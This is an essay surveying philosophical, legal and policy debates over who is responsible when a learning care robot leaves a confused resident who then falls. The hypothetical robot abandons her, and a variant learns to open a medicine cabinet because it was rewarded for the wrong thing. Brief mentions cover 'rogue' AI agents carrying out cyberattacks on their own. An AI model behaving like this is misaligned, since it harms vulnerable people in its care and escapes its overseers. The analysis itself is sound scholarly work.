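In April 2026 the idea of a responsibility gap received a mathematical form. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, list four requirements, or axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome fairly among people and AI systems:

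1. Attributability: only those whose actions made a difference to the outcome get a share.
2. Foreseeability: no one's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome when they acted.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They prove that some groups cannot meet all four. The proof concerns loops in which humans and AI systems influence each other, such as when a doctor reviews a system's recommendations and feeds new information back to it. Each system's level of autonomy is the probability that it does something its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

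Let Λ be the lowest level of autonomy among the AI systems in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that for some outcomes, no member of the loop has foresight greater than 1 − Λ, so no one's share can be greater than that either. If the loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1, and completeness fails, whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n

They call this threshold the accountability horizon. For a loop of two, it is 0.5. Suppose that 80 per cent of the time a robot does things its supervisor would not approve, and that the independence of its beliefs is 0.9. Then Λ is 0.72, the robot and the supervisor can each bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, and the remaining 0.44 belongs to no one. Audits cannot remove this remainder, and greater transparency can do so only by making the robot less autonomous.

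Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples start below the threshold of 0.667. A hospital with five doctors and three AI systems has a Λ of 0.175. A group of financial traders and trading systems has a Λ of 0.621, and exceeds the threshold only when its systems are made more autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, but they say this tests the model's consistency, not whether it describes real organisations.

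The theorem does not fit the care home case well. A robot that imitates good carers should mostly do what a supervisor would approve. If it does something else one time in ten, Λ cannot be above 0.1. There was also no loop between the robot and the supervisor that night, because she was two corridors away and it was not responding to her. Tibebu and Shemtaga find that without such a loop, a fair division is always possible, however autonomous the machine.

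It would be absurd to divide responsibility for the woman's broken hip between her and the robot, even though they responded to each other and so might count as a loop of two. The proof gives outsiders no share of responsibility for the outcomes it concerns, on the ground that their actions do not change how the members of the loop behave. This leaves out the designers, who determined how the robot behaves.

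Two of the axioms, foreseeability and completeness, are doubtful in themselves. Suppose a designer takes a shortcut in training a robot, knowing it gives a resident a one in a hundred chance of a fall. If the resident falls, the foreseeability axiom assigns the designer at most a hundredth of the responsibility. Yet people still blame a drunk driver for a death that was unlikely when he set out. Completeness is questionable because it rules out blameless accidents, such as the loss of the Mars vehicle. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version in which the shares of responsibility need only add up to some figure below one. If that figure is one half, the threshold for a loop of two rises to 0.75.

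In one respect, though, the theorem is too optimistic for Matthias and Sparrow, because it allows machines to bear shares of responsibility. If only humans can bear responsibility, then in a loop of one human and one robot the human's share is at most 1 − Λ, and some responsibility is missing whenever Λ is above zero.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher later came to think that some responsibility gaps are good. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. People can deceive themselves that such a choice was not tragic, delegate it to someone else, or make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences. All of these have drawbacks. Danaher argues that autonomous machines can reduce the drawbacks of delegation, but only if people accept that some responsibility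 gaps are virtuous.

A night carer can face a choice between respecting a frightened woman's wishes and keeping her safe. The carer may regret either decision for years, and a robot that could spare her some of these choices would be a real benefit.

But this benefit depends on the choice being tragic. If the care robot mistook a confused woman for a lucid one, it made an ordinary error. It had walked beside her on earlier nights, so a better option was probably available. Since no one can tell an error from a tragic choice by looking at the network, a manufacturer could call almost any failure tragic.

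Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, compares this to Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, whose wearer can do wrong unseen. He is replying to Peter Königs, a philosopher who accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doesn't think they are a serious problem. Champagne argues that a gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. Danaher can agree that a gap is a loss and still accept it to avoid a greater one. Champagne's point about incentives is stronger. He argues that any pressure on companies must come before they release a robot, because afterwards they can deny any causal link to what it decided.

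A robot's opacity is also partly its manufacturer's choice, because the manufacturer decides how long to test it, whether it will keep learning after the sale and how much to reveal about its training. If ignorance is an excuse, a company that tests thoroughly exposes itself to more blame than a rival that does not. Matthias's premises give no basis for distinguishing these companies, because they concern whether a maker had control and not why it lacked it. Danaher's argument gives no reason to excuse either company, since a robot could relieve a night carer of a terrible decision while its manufacturer remained responsible for how it was built.

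## The view that makers, trainers and users remain responsible

Many philosophers accept that nobody could have predicted what the robot would do that night, but still think people are responsible for it. Someone decided to leave a confused woman in the care of a machine whose behaviour no one fully understood, and had as much control over that decision as people have over most things they do.

### Taking the risk

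*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI and law, compares such a decision to that of a driver with epilepsy who knows he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway. He has a seizure and badly injures a cyclist. Although he had no control over the car when it hit her, people would still hold him responsible, because he knew about the risk and chose to take it. The chapter also uses Sparrow's example of the child soldier, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that an officer who gives a child a gun is responsible for the deaths of any civilians the child kills, precisely because he knew he could not control what the child did.

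The driver did not need to know when the seizure would come, or whom he would hit, to be responsible. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows, or should know, that it could kill civilians. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility could remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a fall is among the most foreseeable accidents in a care home. Harm would be harder to foresee if the robot had learned to open the medicine cabinet because residents thanked it for the sweet-tasting pills.

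However, knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Every driver knows that cars kill people, but nobody blames a careful driver for an accident she could not avoid. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because he took an unreasonable risk. Similarly, the care home's manager is to blame only if it was unreasonable to put the robot on the night shift. It probably was if she could have afforded a second carer, or if she never asked how the robot behaved with confused residents. But if the robot prevented more falls than the tired human it replaced, she may have made the right decision and been unlucky.

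### Königs's two challenges

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, places the burden of proof on the pessimists. He counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone, and asks when this happens.

He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she has sent it out, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do, and she makes no effort to identify the risks beforehand. The vehicle injures some bystanders. She is clearly to blame, because she was negligent. So there is no responsibility gap when someone was careless, and even more clearly none when someone meant to cause harm.

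The pessimists must therefore say either that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to believe, or that it excuses only people who took proper care. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine are not usually to blame for accidents either, so it is unclear what difference the autonomy makes.

Matthias could reply that autonomy might make blameless harm more common, even if it does not excuse anyone who would otherwise be to blame. When an ordinary hoist drops a resident, investigators will often find a worn strap that someone should have replaced. With a learning robot, they might more often find that everyone had been careful. That would be a real change, though a smaller one than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests.

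Königs also challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain why the gaps would matter. The usual worry is that companies will become careless if nobody can hold them responsible. Königs argues that a gap never protects a careless company, which would still face blame, the duty to pay for damage, and punishment. Sparrow claims that respect for the dead requires someone to be responsible, but Königs replies that people can show respect in other ways, such as building a monument or observing a minute's silence. Such gestures would not satisfy the woman's family, who want to know why she fell.

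Champagne's reply that a gap is a problem by definition does not settle much, because Königs had anticipated it and says that on such a definition he would deny that gaps exist. Champagne also objects that Königs asks the impossible of his engineer, because nobody can "foresee and limit" the actions of a truly autonomous robot. He compares such a robot to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys who choose their own direction. If a robot like this murdered people, he says, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it.

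The makers of a robot that learned from examples have some control over how it behaves, even if they might have none over a robot with free will. A care robot trained on recordings from a neglectful home would treat residents differently from one trained on recordings from a good home. Makers can't foresee everything such a robot will do, but they can influence how likely it is to walk away from someone who needs help, and they can test whether it does.

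### The robot's teachers

The strongest reason to think a virtuous robot's trainers are responsible is an analogy with moral education. *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021) notes that in Aristotle's theory, family and community guide a person who is acquiring virtue. A robot that learns from exemplars and corrections has something like teachers, and people often hold parents and teachers partly responsible for what children do.

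Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, drew this comparison soon after Matthias's article appeared. Parents and tutors who fail to educate or supervise a child sometimes have to answer for the damage the child does, even if no clear causal chain connects them to it, and so do pet owners. They conclude that there is no responsibility gap, because societies have long known how to deal with such cases. But their argument moves from moral responsibility to liability, so the woman's family could accept all of it and still wonder whether anyone is to blame.

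Aristotle held that people are partly responsible for their own characters because they keep choosing the actions that form them. The parents of a cruel man of forty can therefore say that he has had plenty of time to become kinder. Sparrow relied on this idea when he compared programmers to the parents of grown children. But the care robot can't notice that it has become inattentive and resolve to do better, so responsibility for its character can never pass from its trainers to the robot.

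The trainers also have far more power than any teacher. The robot's designers chose the network, the recordings and the rewards, whereas a teacher does not choose her pupils' temperaments or families and sees them for only a few hours a day. The designers could also run the same night in simulation ten thousand times, and they could decide not to sell the robot. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that human virtues grow out of natural desires, which AI systems do not have. If so, the designers had to provide a substitute, and they therefore shaped a part of the robot's character that no one chooses for a child.

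In another respect, the trainers of a neural network are worse off than teachers, because they see only what the robot did, not why. A father who sees his daughter give her brother a toy can ask her for her reason. If she says she wanted him to stop crying so that she could hear the television, he knows she still has something to learn. The trainers can't check in this way, so they may mean to reward the robot for respecting a refusal but teach it to hurry instead. This makes their mistake easier to excuse, but the problem is well known in this kind of training, so they had good reason to test whether the robot still stayed with people when staying took longer.

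People forgive parents a great deal because raising children is worth the risk that some will turn out badly. A manufacturer can't use this excuse so easily, because it could have sold a simpler machine.

Different people also do different parts of the teaching. The carers in the recordings set the example, but those who did not know that a robot would copy them were more like adults whom a child overhears than like teachers. The firm that chose the recordings was closer to a teacher. If it left out night shifts because they were awkward to film, it is partly responsible for what the robot never learned. Whoever rewarded the robot for finishing its round quickly taught it to rush.

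The comparison therefore supports holding the trainers responsible for the robot's general tendencies, even more than teachers are for their pupils' tendencies. It gives less support for blaming them for a single act. The trainers are to blame for the fall if the robot regularly abandoned confused residents in dim light and a reasonable test would have revealed this, but they may not be if it did so once in ten thousand nights.

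### Entanglement

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that designers have to take responsibility even when they are not to blame, because they are morally entangled with the systems they make. Similarly, a parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and see to the repair, even if she supervised the child well. Her relationship to the child gives her a responsibility that an unrelated person doesn't have.

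Goetze's argument applies particularly well to a robot trained in virtue, because its designers set out to give it a character and presumably took some pride in the result. If they accept praise when the robot is patient with a frightened resident, they can't easily disown its behaviour when it leaves her alone. But the family can't use entanglement to determine which of the people involved should come forward. Entanglement also doesn't justify punishing any of them, since it applies to people who did nothing wrong.

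### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people. He begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and go home. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, which could simply be that he did his best and what happened was beyond his control.

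Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It is enough for a person to be answerable in this way that

1. they caused the harm or contributed to it, and
2. they had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The person need not have been at fault. In that respect this responsibility resembles strict liability, but the person owes an explanation, and escapes blame if they can show that they took proper care. Kiener supports the idea with the legal philosopher John Gardner's principle that a reason does not disappear when a person fails to satisfy it. For example, a father who could not take his children to the beach as promised should take them the next day or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver had reason to protect the child, and answering to the parents is now the next best thing he can do.

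Kiener's conditions give fairly clear results for the fall:

| Person | Contributed to the fall? | Obliged to guard against falls? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Yes, through the training | Yes | Yes |
| Firm that supplied the recordings | Yes, through its selection | Yes, if it knew what they were for | Probably |
| Carers in the recordings | Perhaps very slightly | Not if they were unaware of the robot | Probably not |
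| Manager of the home | Yes, by using the robot at night | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor | Only if failing to step in counts | Yes | Perhaps |

Each of these people can be fully answerable. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that one person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are involved. If two people each do enough to cause a death, neither can use the other's involvement as an excuse. This conflicts with the completeness axiom in Tibebu and Shemtaga's *The Accountability Horizon*, under which shares of responsibility must add up to 1. If Kiener and Zimmerman are right, responsibility has no fixed total, so the shares of the people involved cannot fall short of one.

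So many people are answerable that holding all of them to account is impractical, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that someone could volunteer, such as the manufacturer's chief executive. By taking responsibility, she would give the family permission to hold her answerable, so they would do her no injustice.

The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than Kiener makes it. He says that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and that it can be appropriate to approach them first. The family could reasonably, and not arbitrarily, start with the manufacturer because it knows the most and had the most control.

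A more serious difficulty is that the family might get little from these answers. Kiener says that answering does not require a detailed account of what happened, so people can answer for a network they do not understand. Someone from each of the five rows of the table could sincerely say that they took care and are sorry, and the family would still not know why the robot left. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered to each other in this way, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. But with an opaque robot, the missing explanation may be what would have revealed the fault.

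### Many hands

Political theorists and ethicists call this broader difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be very hard to work out who is responsible for what. The handbook chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship's designers had not given the captain a warning light. Several people were responsible, so there was no gap in responsibility, but each person's share still had to be worked out.

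Robots make this harder. Tóth, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *The Dawn of the AI Robots*, observe that the people who may be responsible for a robot's actions can be in different organisations and places, and can have done their part at different times. The carers made their recordings months before the woman fell, perhaps in another country. On the ferry, investigators could at least see that the doors were open. The equivalent fault in the robot might be a missing set of recordings, whose effect on the network nobody can isolate.

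### Can an optimiser respect a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, tries to close the responsibility gap by arguing that machines of this kind can't bear any responsibility at all. Her subject is language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's rankings of a model's answers into a reward. She holds that an agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute and be able to stop at once when it is about to cross one, however much it would gain by going on.

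Sarma argues that systems that optimise meet neither condition, because training combines everything that should matter into a single number. If a care robot's training values safety at 100 points, the robot will give up safety for anything worth 101. A larger penalty only raises that threshold. She concludes that the responsibility gap is an illusion, and that designers are responsible for how they built the system, the organisations that use it for the setting they put it in, and operators for checking what it does.

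Sarma's argument that the machine is not responsible does not by itself show that people are. Matthias also thought this about the machine, but inferred that perhaps no one is responsible. Sarma needs a further argument, such as the one about knowingly taking a risk.

Her conditions also probably do not describe what went wrong in the care home. The robot had to weigh a resident's wishes against her safety, as a good carer does, and it seems to have weighed them badly, but it did not cross a line that it should have treated as absolute. Stopping would not have helped, since the resident fell because the robot stopped helping her.

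Sarma's account of the people who check such systems is more useful. AI produces work so quickly that organisations allow less time for checking it. The checkers then stop exercising judgment and look only for the expected format. She says this removes the only part of the system that could be accountable.

### What users owe

Most users of a care robot will never understand its network. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) ask how people can responsibly use systems they don't understand, and answer by appealing to the user's own virtues. Their examples are military, but they mean the argument to apply more widely.

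They think that people should by default not use an opaque system. They allow an exception because they see judgment as a limited resource, which tiredness and stress deplete and rest restores. Suppose a commander can handle the present threats herself, but will make dangerous mistakes if the enemy opens another front. She should first look for a subordinate who can help or a system that works predictably. If there is none, she may hand over a narrow task to an opaque system, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgment for the rest. Even then, nobody should use a system without knowing roughly how it works and what mistakes it might make.

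A pressure mat that rings a bell when someone gets out of bed is predictable and cheap, so the care home's manager should have considered it first. If she still needed the robot, she could have restricted it to residents who were reliably lucid, or had it call the supervisor whenever anyone refused help at night. Wood and Rebera also compare skilled users to animal handlers, who learn to read small signs of what an animal is about to do. Staff could learn to read the robot this way if they spent enough time with it, but the supervisor, two corridors away, had no chance to do so.

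A care home could misuse this argument. If the owners cut the night staff until the supervisor can't cope, she really won't be able to rely on her own judgment, and relying on the robot may be her best option. The owners would be to blame, not the supervisor, because they created the shortage that made the robot seem necessary.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that someone like the supervisor can be blamed anyway. In her account, the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot switched off. Public attention centred on the pilots' errors, though years of reliable automation had left pilots with little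 practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

It can be fair to blame the nearest person if she had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Wood and Rebera list ways a human supervisor can lack these: she may not understand the system, may be unable to watch every step or react fast enough, or may trust the machine too much. She would deserve blame if she had ignored an alarm to finish a film, but not if the home counted her as supervising the robot while she was bathing someone else, because her supervisory role would then exist mainly so that someone could be blamed.

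### Negligence and crime

The legal counterpart of this view is negligence. In common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused them harm. Courts generally require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. So without reading the network, the woman's family could show that the manufacturer never tested the robot with confused residents at night. Causation would be harder to prove, because they would have to show that such testing would probably have prevented the fall. Criminal liability usually requires more than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness or a gross departure from reasonable care.

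No court seems to have ruled on a case involving a robot with learned ethics, and the closest cases involve cars. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

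That one person was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who according to the investigators was looking at her phone. They named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. In 2019 prosecutors decided that there was no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez did neglect her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but the outcome still fits Elish's description because only the person in the car was prosecuted, although the investigators had also criticised the company.

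In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case, the manufacturer and the driver shared the fault for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

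The claims concerned a defective design and a failure to warn drivers, so this was not purely a negligence case. But Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury must have found one or the other. The verdict is not yet final. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court on 9 July 2026 to overturn it, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

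These cases show that courts can decide who was at fault in an accident involving a complex automated system, and that a user's carelessness does not necessarily excuse the maker. The jury's percentages also offer a practical way to deal with the problem of many hands. However, they divide the damages and need not measure moral responsibility, which on Kiener's view is not divided into shares.

The cases show much less about learned ethics. Everyone agrees that both cars should have stopped, but a court would first have to decide whether a good carer would have stayed with the woman. The Tempe investigators could also reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg from one moment to the next, which the engineers in the care home can't do for their robot. Both drivers were supposed to be watching the road, whereas a care robot is useful at night largely because nobody has to watch it.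 A court would therefore have nobody comparable to a distracted driver to assign most of the fault to.

### Proposals in the US Senate

In September 2026, some US senators discussed a "duty of care" that would make the companies behind AI systems more clearly responsible, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles negligence law, except that a company would have to show it was careful before anyone was hurt.

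On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, which carry out cyberattacks or other harmful acts on their own. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, called for new regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By the next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Supporters of such liability argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

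A bill about hacking would not help the woman's family, but it rests on the same idea, that people who build and use an autonomous system should answer for what it does. The same autumn, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raised a difficulty for that idea. His *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm other people. If the makers and the manager were careful, a negligence claim would fail, and the woman would have to pay for her broken hip herself unless the law allowed compensation without fault.

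## The view that the robot itself can bear responsibility

If everyone who made, trained and used the care robot took proper care, only the robot is left to hold responsible, but few philosophers think it would make sense to blame it. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots cannot be morally responsible, because they lack features such as consciousness and empathy and because holding them accountable seems senseless. Two more modest claims do have serious defenders. One is that a robot can be a moral agent, and even accountable, without being a fitting target of blame. The other is that the law could make a robot owe damages, as it does a company, whatever the robot is like inside.

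### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue for the first claim from what an observer can see. The features an observer chooses to look at make up what they call a level of abstraction. At a given level, something is an agent if it is

1. interactive, so that it changes its state in response to its surroundings;
2. autonomous, so that it can also change its state without a stimulus;
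3. adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. In their example, a viewer watches two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both respond to a patient, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier cases. H kills the patient, while W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but the viewer cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

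Whether the care robot counts as an agent depends on the level chosen. The family saw it behave differently from night to night, so to them it looks like an agent. If the maker fixed its weights before delivery, the engineers know that its rules never changed, so at their level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the dog treats the search as a game. Their human example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains the practical appeal of separating the two ideas. When a system is too complex for anyone to divide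 responsibility among the people behind it, people can still modify or delete the system itself.

However, accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is much less than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it doesn't require the agent to explain anything to anyone. If someone told the woman's family that the robot was accountable for the fall in this sense, the family would learn only that the robot let her go, which they already knew.

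Their account of good and evil is more useful. An agent is good if its behaviour stays within an agreed tolerance and evil if it does not. An inspectorate could decide, for example, that a care robot may leave a resident at risk of falling no more than once in a thousand such nights, and withdraw any model that does worse. Nobody would need to interpret the network to apply this rule, but people would have to choose the figure and justify it to the family.

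### Sullins's robot nurse

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, asks for more. On his view, a robot is a moral agent if

1. no programmer, operator or user directly controls it;
2. people can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm;
3. its behaviour makes sense only if it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

Sullins does not require the robot to have consciousness or free will, and its intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent. He thinks this is fair because nobody can prove that humans have intentions in the strongest sense either. His example is a robot that looks after elderly people as a nurse would and understands its duties to them.

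The care robot meets the first condition, since the supervisor was two corridors away. On the earlier nights it arguably met the other two as well, because it walked beside a woman who was telling it to go away, and the natural explanation is that it was looking after her. On the night of the fall, the engineers wondered about the dim light and her tone of voice rather than the robot's intentions. So by Sullins's test, the robot seems less like a moral agent when someone has to answer for its behaviour than when it behaves well.

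Sullins does not think that robots of the first kind exist yet. He would treat lesser machines like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators. He therefore largely agrees, in today's cases, with those who hold people responsible.

An older objection to robot agency is that robots only do what people have programmed them to do. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord illustrated this with a robot called PERI, whose program determined whether it held on to a globe, representing a good act, or dropped it, representing a bad one. Adding a random element to the program would have made PERI less predictable but no freer. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so an argument that denies agency to PERI would also deny it to people.

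Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with all the usual capacities of a moral agent would lack autonomy, because engineers produced it. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, for whom a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to have their values. This version of the argument is harder to answer, because although Sullins could again point to upbringing, most people can come to reject some of what their parents taught them, and the care robot could not reconsider the recordings that shaped it. If a future robot could do so, it would be harder to deny it autonomy merely because engineers produced it.

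### Behaving virtuously without being virtuous

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, deny that a robot modelled on virtue ethics has a character, which might otherwise make it seem a better candidate for responsibility than PERI. They follow Aristotle in holding that a virtuous person performs the right actions, with the right feelings and in the right way, and argue that robots meet none of these conditions.

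Present robots have no feelings, but supporters of moral machines will say it is unfair to demand them, so Constantinescu and Crisp set that requirement aside to see whether a robot could meet the rest. They then split the requirement of acting in the right way into two, acting for the right reasons and acting in the right circumstances, which leaves three requirements to examine.

On right action, they imagine a child in the path of a vehicle, who might be pushed to safety by a person, a robot or a stone rolling down a hillside. They accept that a robot with a general aim such as protecting children, which it must work out how to apply, acts more like the person than like the stone. But they distinguish doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, which requires meeting Aristotle's three conditions. They say a machine could perhaps soon meet two of these, acting with knowledge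 and choosing an act for its own sake. They think it could not meet the third, acting from a firm character, because character belongs to a whole life.

The right reasons are part of who a virtuous person is, and she takes pleasure in acting on them. Someone who is merely self-controlled does the same thing against her inclinations. A robot has no inclinations to follow or resist, and Constantinescu and Crisp describe its behaviour as calculation from data that people gave it. Acting in the right circumstances requires practical wisdom, which depends on experience of life and some idea of what a good life is. There is also no agreed body of ethical truths to use as training data. Constantinescu and Crisp regard what Berberich and Diepold call learning as only training of the kind a dog receives. They conclude that robots can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least for now, and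 leave the distant future open.

The three arguments are not equally good. A robot with fixed weights has a more stable disposition than any human carer, so it does not lack firmness as such. It is also hard to see how a machine could choose an act for its own sake, which they accept it might, yet be unable to act for the right reasons. Their point about practical wisdom fits the care robot best. The robot behaved well while the situation resembled its recordings, but failed when it had to judge what a particular confused woman needed.

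Even if Constantinescu and Crisp are right that a robot can't be virtuous, it doesn't follow that it can't be responsible. Cruel and careless people aren't virtuous either, and they are the people we usually blame. Blame requires only that someone was able to recognise reasons to act better. Constantinescu and Crisp's arguments count against the robot's responsibility only because the robot entirely lacks some of what they say virtue requires, such as understanding and motivation, whereas a careless carer has these and fails to use them.

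The care robot would fail even a test that looked only at behaviour. A sceptic might favour such a test because nobody can look inside a human carer either, and Danaher has argued along these lines that robots can have significant moral status if they behave roughly as beings with that status do. But after a fall, a human carer would answer questions, perhaps with some distress, and change how she worked, whereas the care robot did none of this.

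### The word "ethical"

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, thinks it is a mistake even to describe current robots as moral or ethical. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, she traces morality to the biology of mammals, which feel pain and fear and extend their concern for themselves to their young and companions. A robot has no living body and cannot care what happens to itself or to a resident.

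One of Sharkey's examples is an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a small robot tried to stop other robots, standing in for people, from entering an area that represented a hole. When two were in danger, it sometimes dithered between them. The researchers called the robot "minimally ethical", but Sharkey would say only that it had a safety function. Winfield later worked on a guessing game in which a robot could warn a player who was heading for the wrong place. With different programming, the same robot could race the player to the prize or deceive them.

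Sharkey worries that such words make it easier for people to overlook their own part in what a machine does. She cites Deborah Johnson's example of a landmine. The people who laid it are still responsible when it explodes long after they have left. They would also be responsible if the mine decided for itself whether to explode, because people would have helped set the rules it followed. If the maker of the care robot advertises it as virtuous, the home may trust it with tasks it can't do. And if the maker later says that the robot made a poor moral decision, this sounds like an explanation but leaves out everyone who trained it.

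Her argument that robots lack the necessary biology is less secure, since explaining how mammals became moral does not rule out other ways of becoming moral. Her practical advice does not depend on this argument. She would rather keep robots out of situations that need moral judgment than try to make them ethical, and she says such situations arise in the care of vulnerable older people, for example.

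### What anyone could do to the robot

If the home still decided to hold the robot to account, the engineers could retrain it with more recordings of night shifts, or the home could withdraw it from service. Neither measure would be punishment, even if they described it as a penalty.

It is just to punish someone only for a wrong he has done. Retraining a robot does not require a past wrong. If the engineers had found the fault in a test the week before the robot let a woman fall, they should have retrained it then, although it had harmed nobody. They should also retrain every other robot with the same network, although only one of them let her fall. Withdrawing the robots would make sense for the same reason, as it does when a manufacturer recalls cars with bad brakes.

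Punishment also expresses condemnation, which the offender is supposed to feel or at least understand. Sparrow therefore thought that no one could punish a machine unless it could suffer. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* likewise ties censure to conscious states such as shame. The family might feel some relief at seeing the robot dismantled, but their relief would not make the dismantling a punishment.

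Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, suggest something closer to accountability in Bovens's sense. They want artificial agents that can account for what they have done and demand accounts from others. An agent would report what happened, answer questions, and then receive a judgment. The judgment could lead to a sanction, but also to correcting the failure, compensation, or changes that prevent a repetition.

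In their fictional example, robots deliver supplies and rescue people after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that is not on its map, and arrives hours late. By then, the wounded people waiting for it are much worse. The human operator asks the robot why it did not request a new map. It replies that for a mission like this one, its rules allow it to request one only if the current map is at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots. She also postpones maintenance so that the mapping drones can fly more often, and several of them later break down. Her supervisor finds that she had not consulted a technician.

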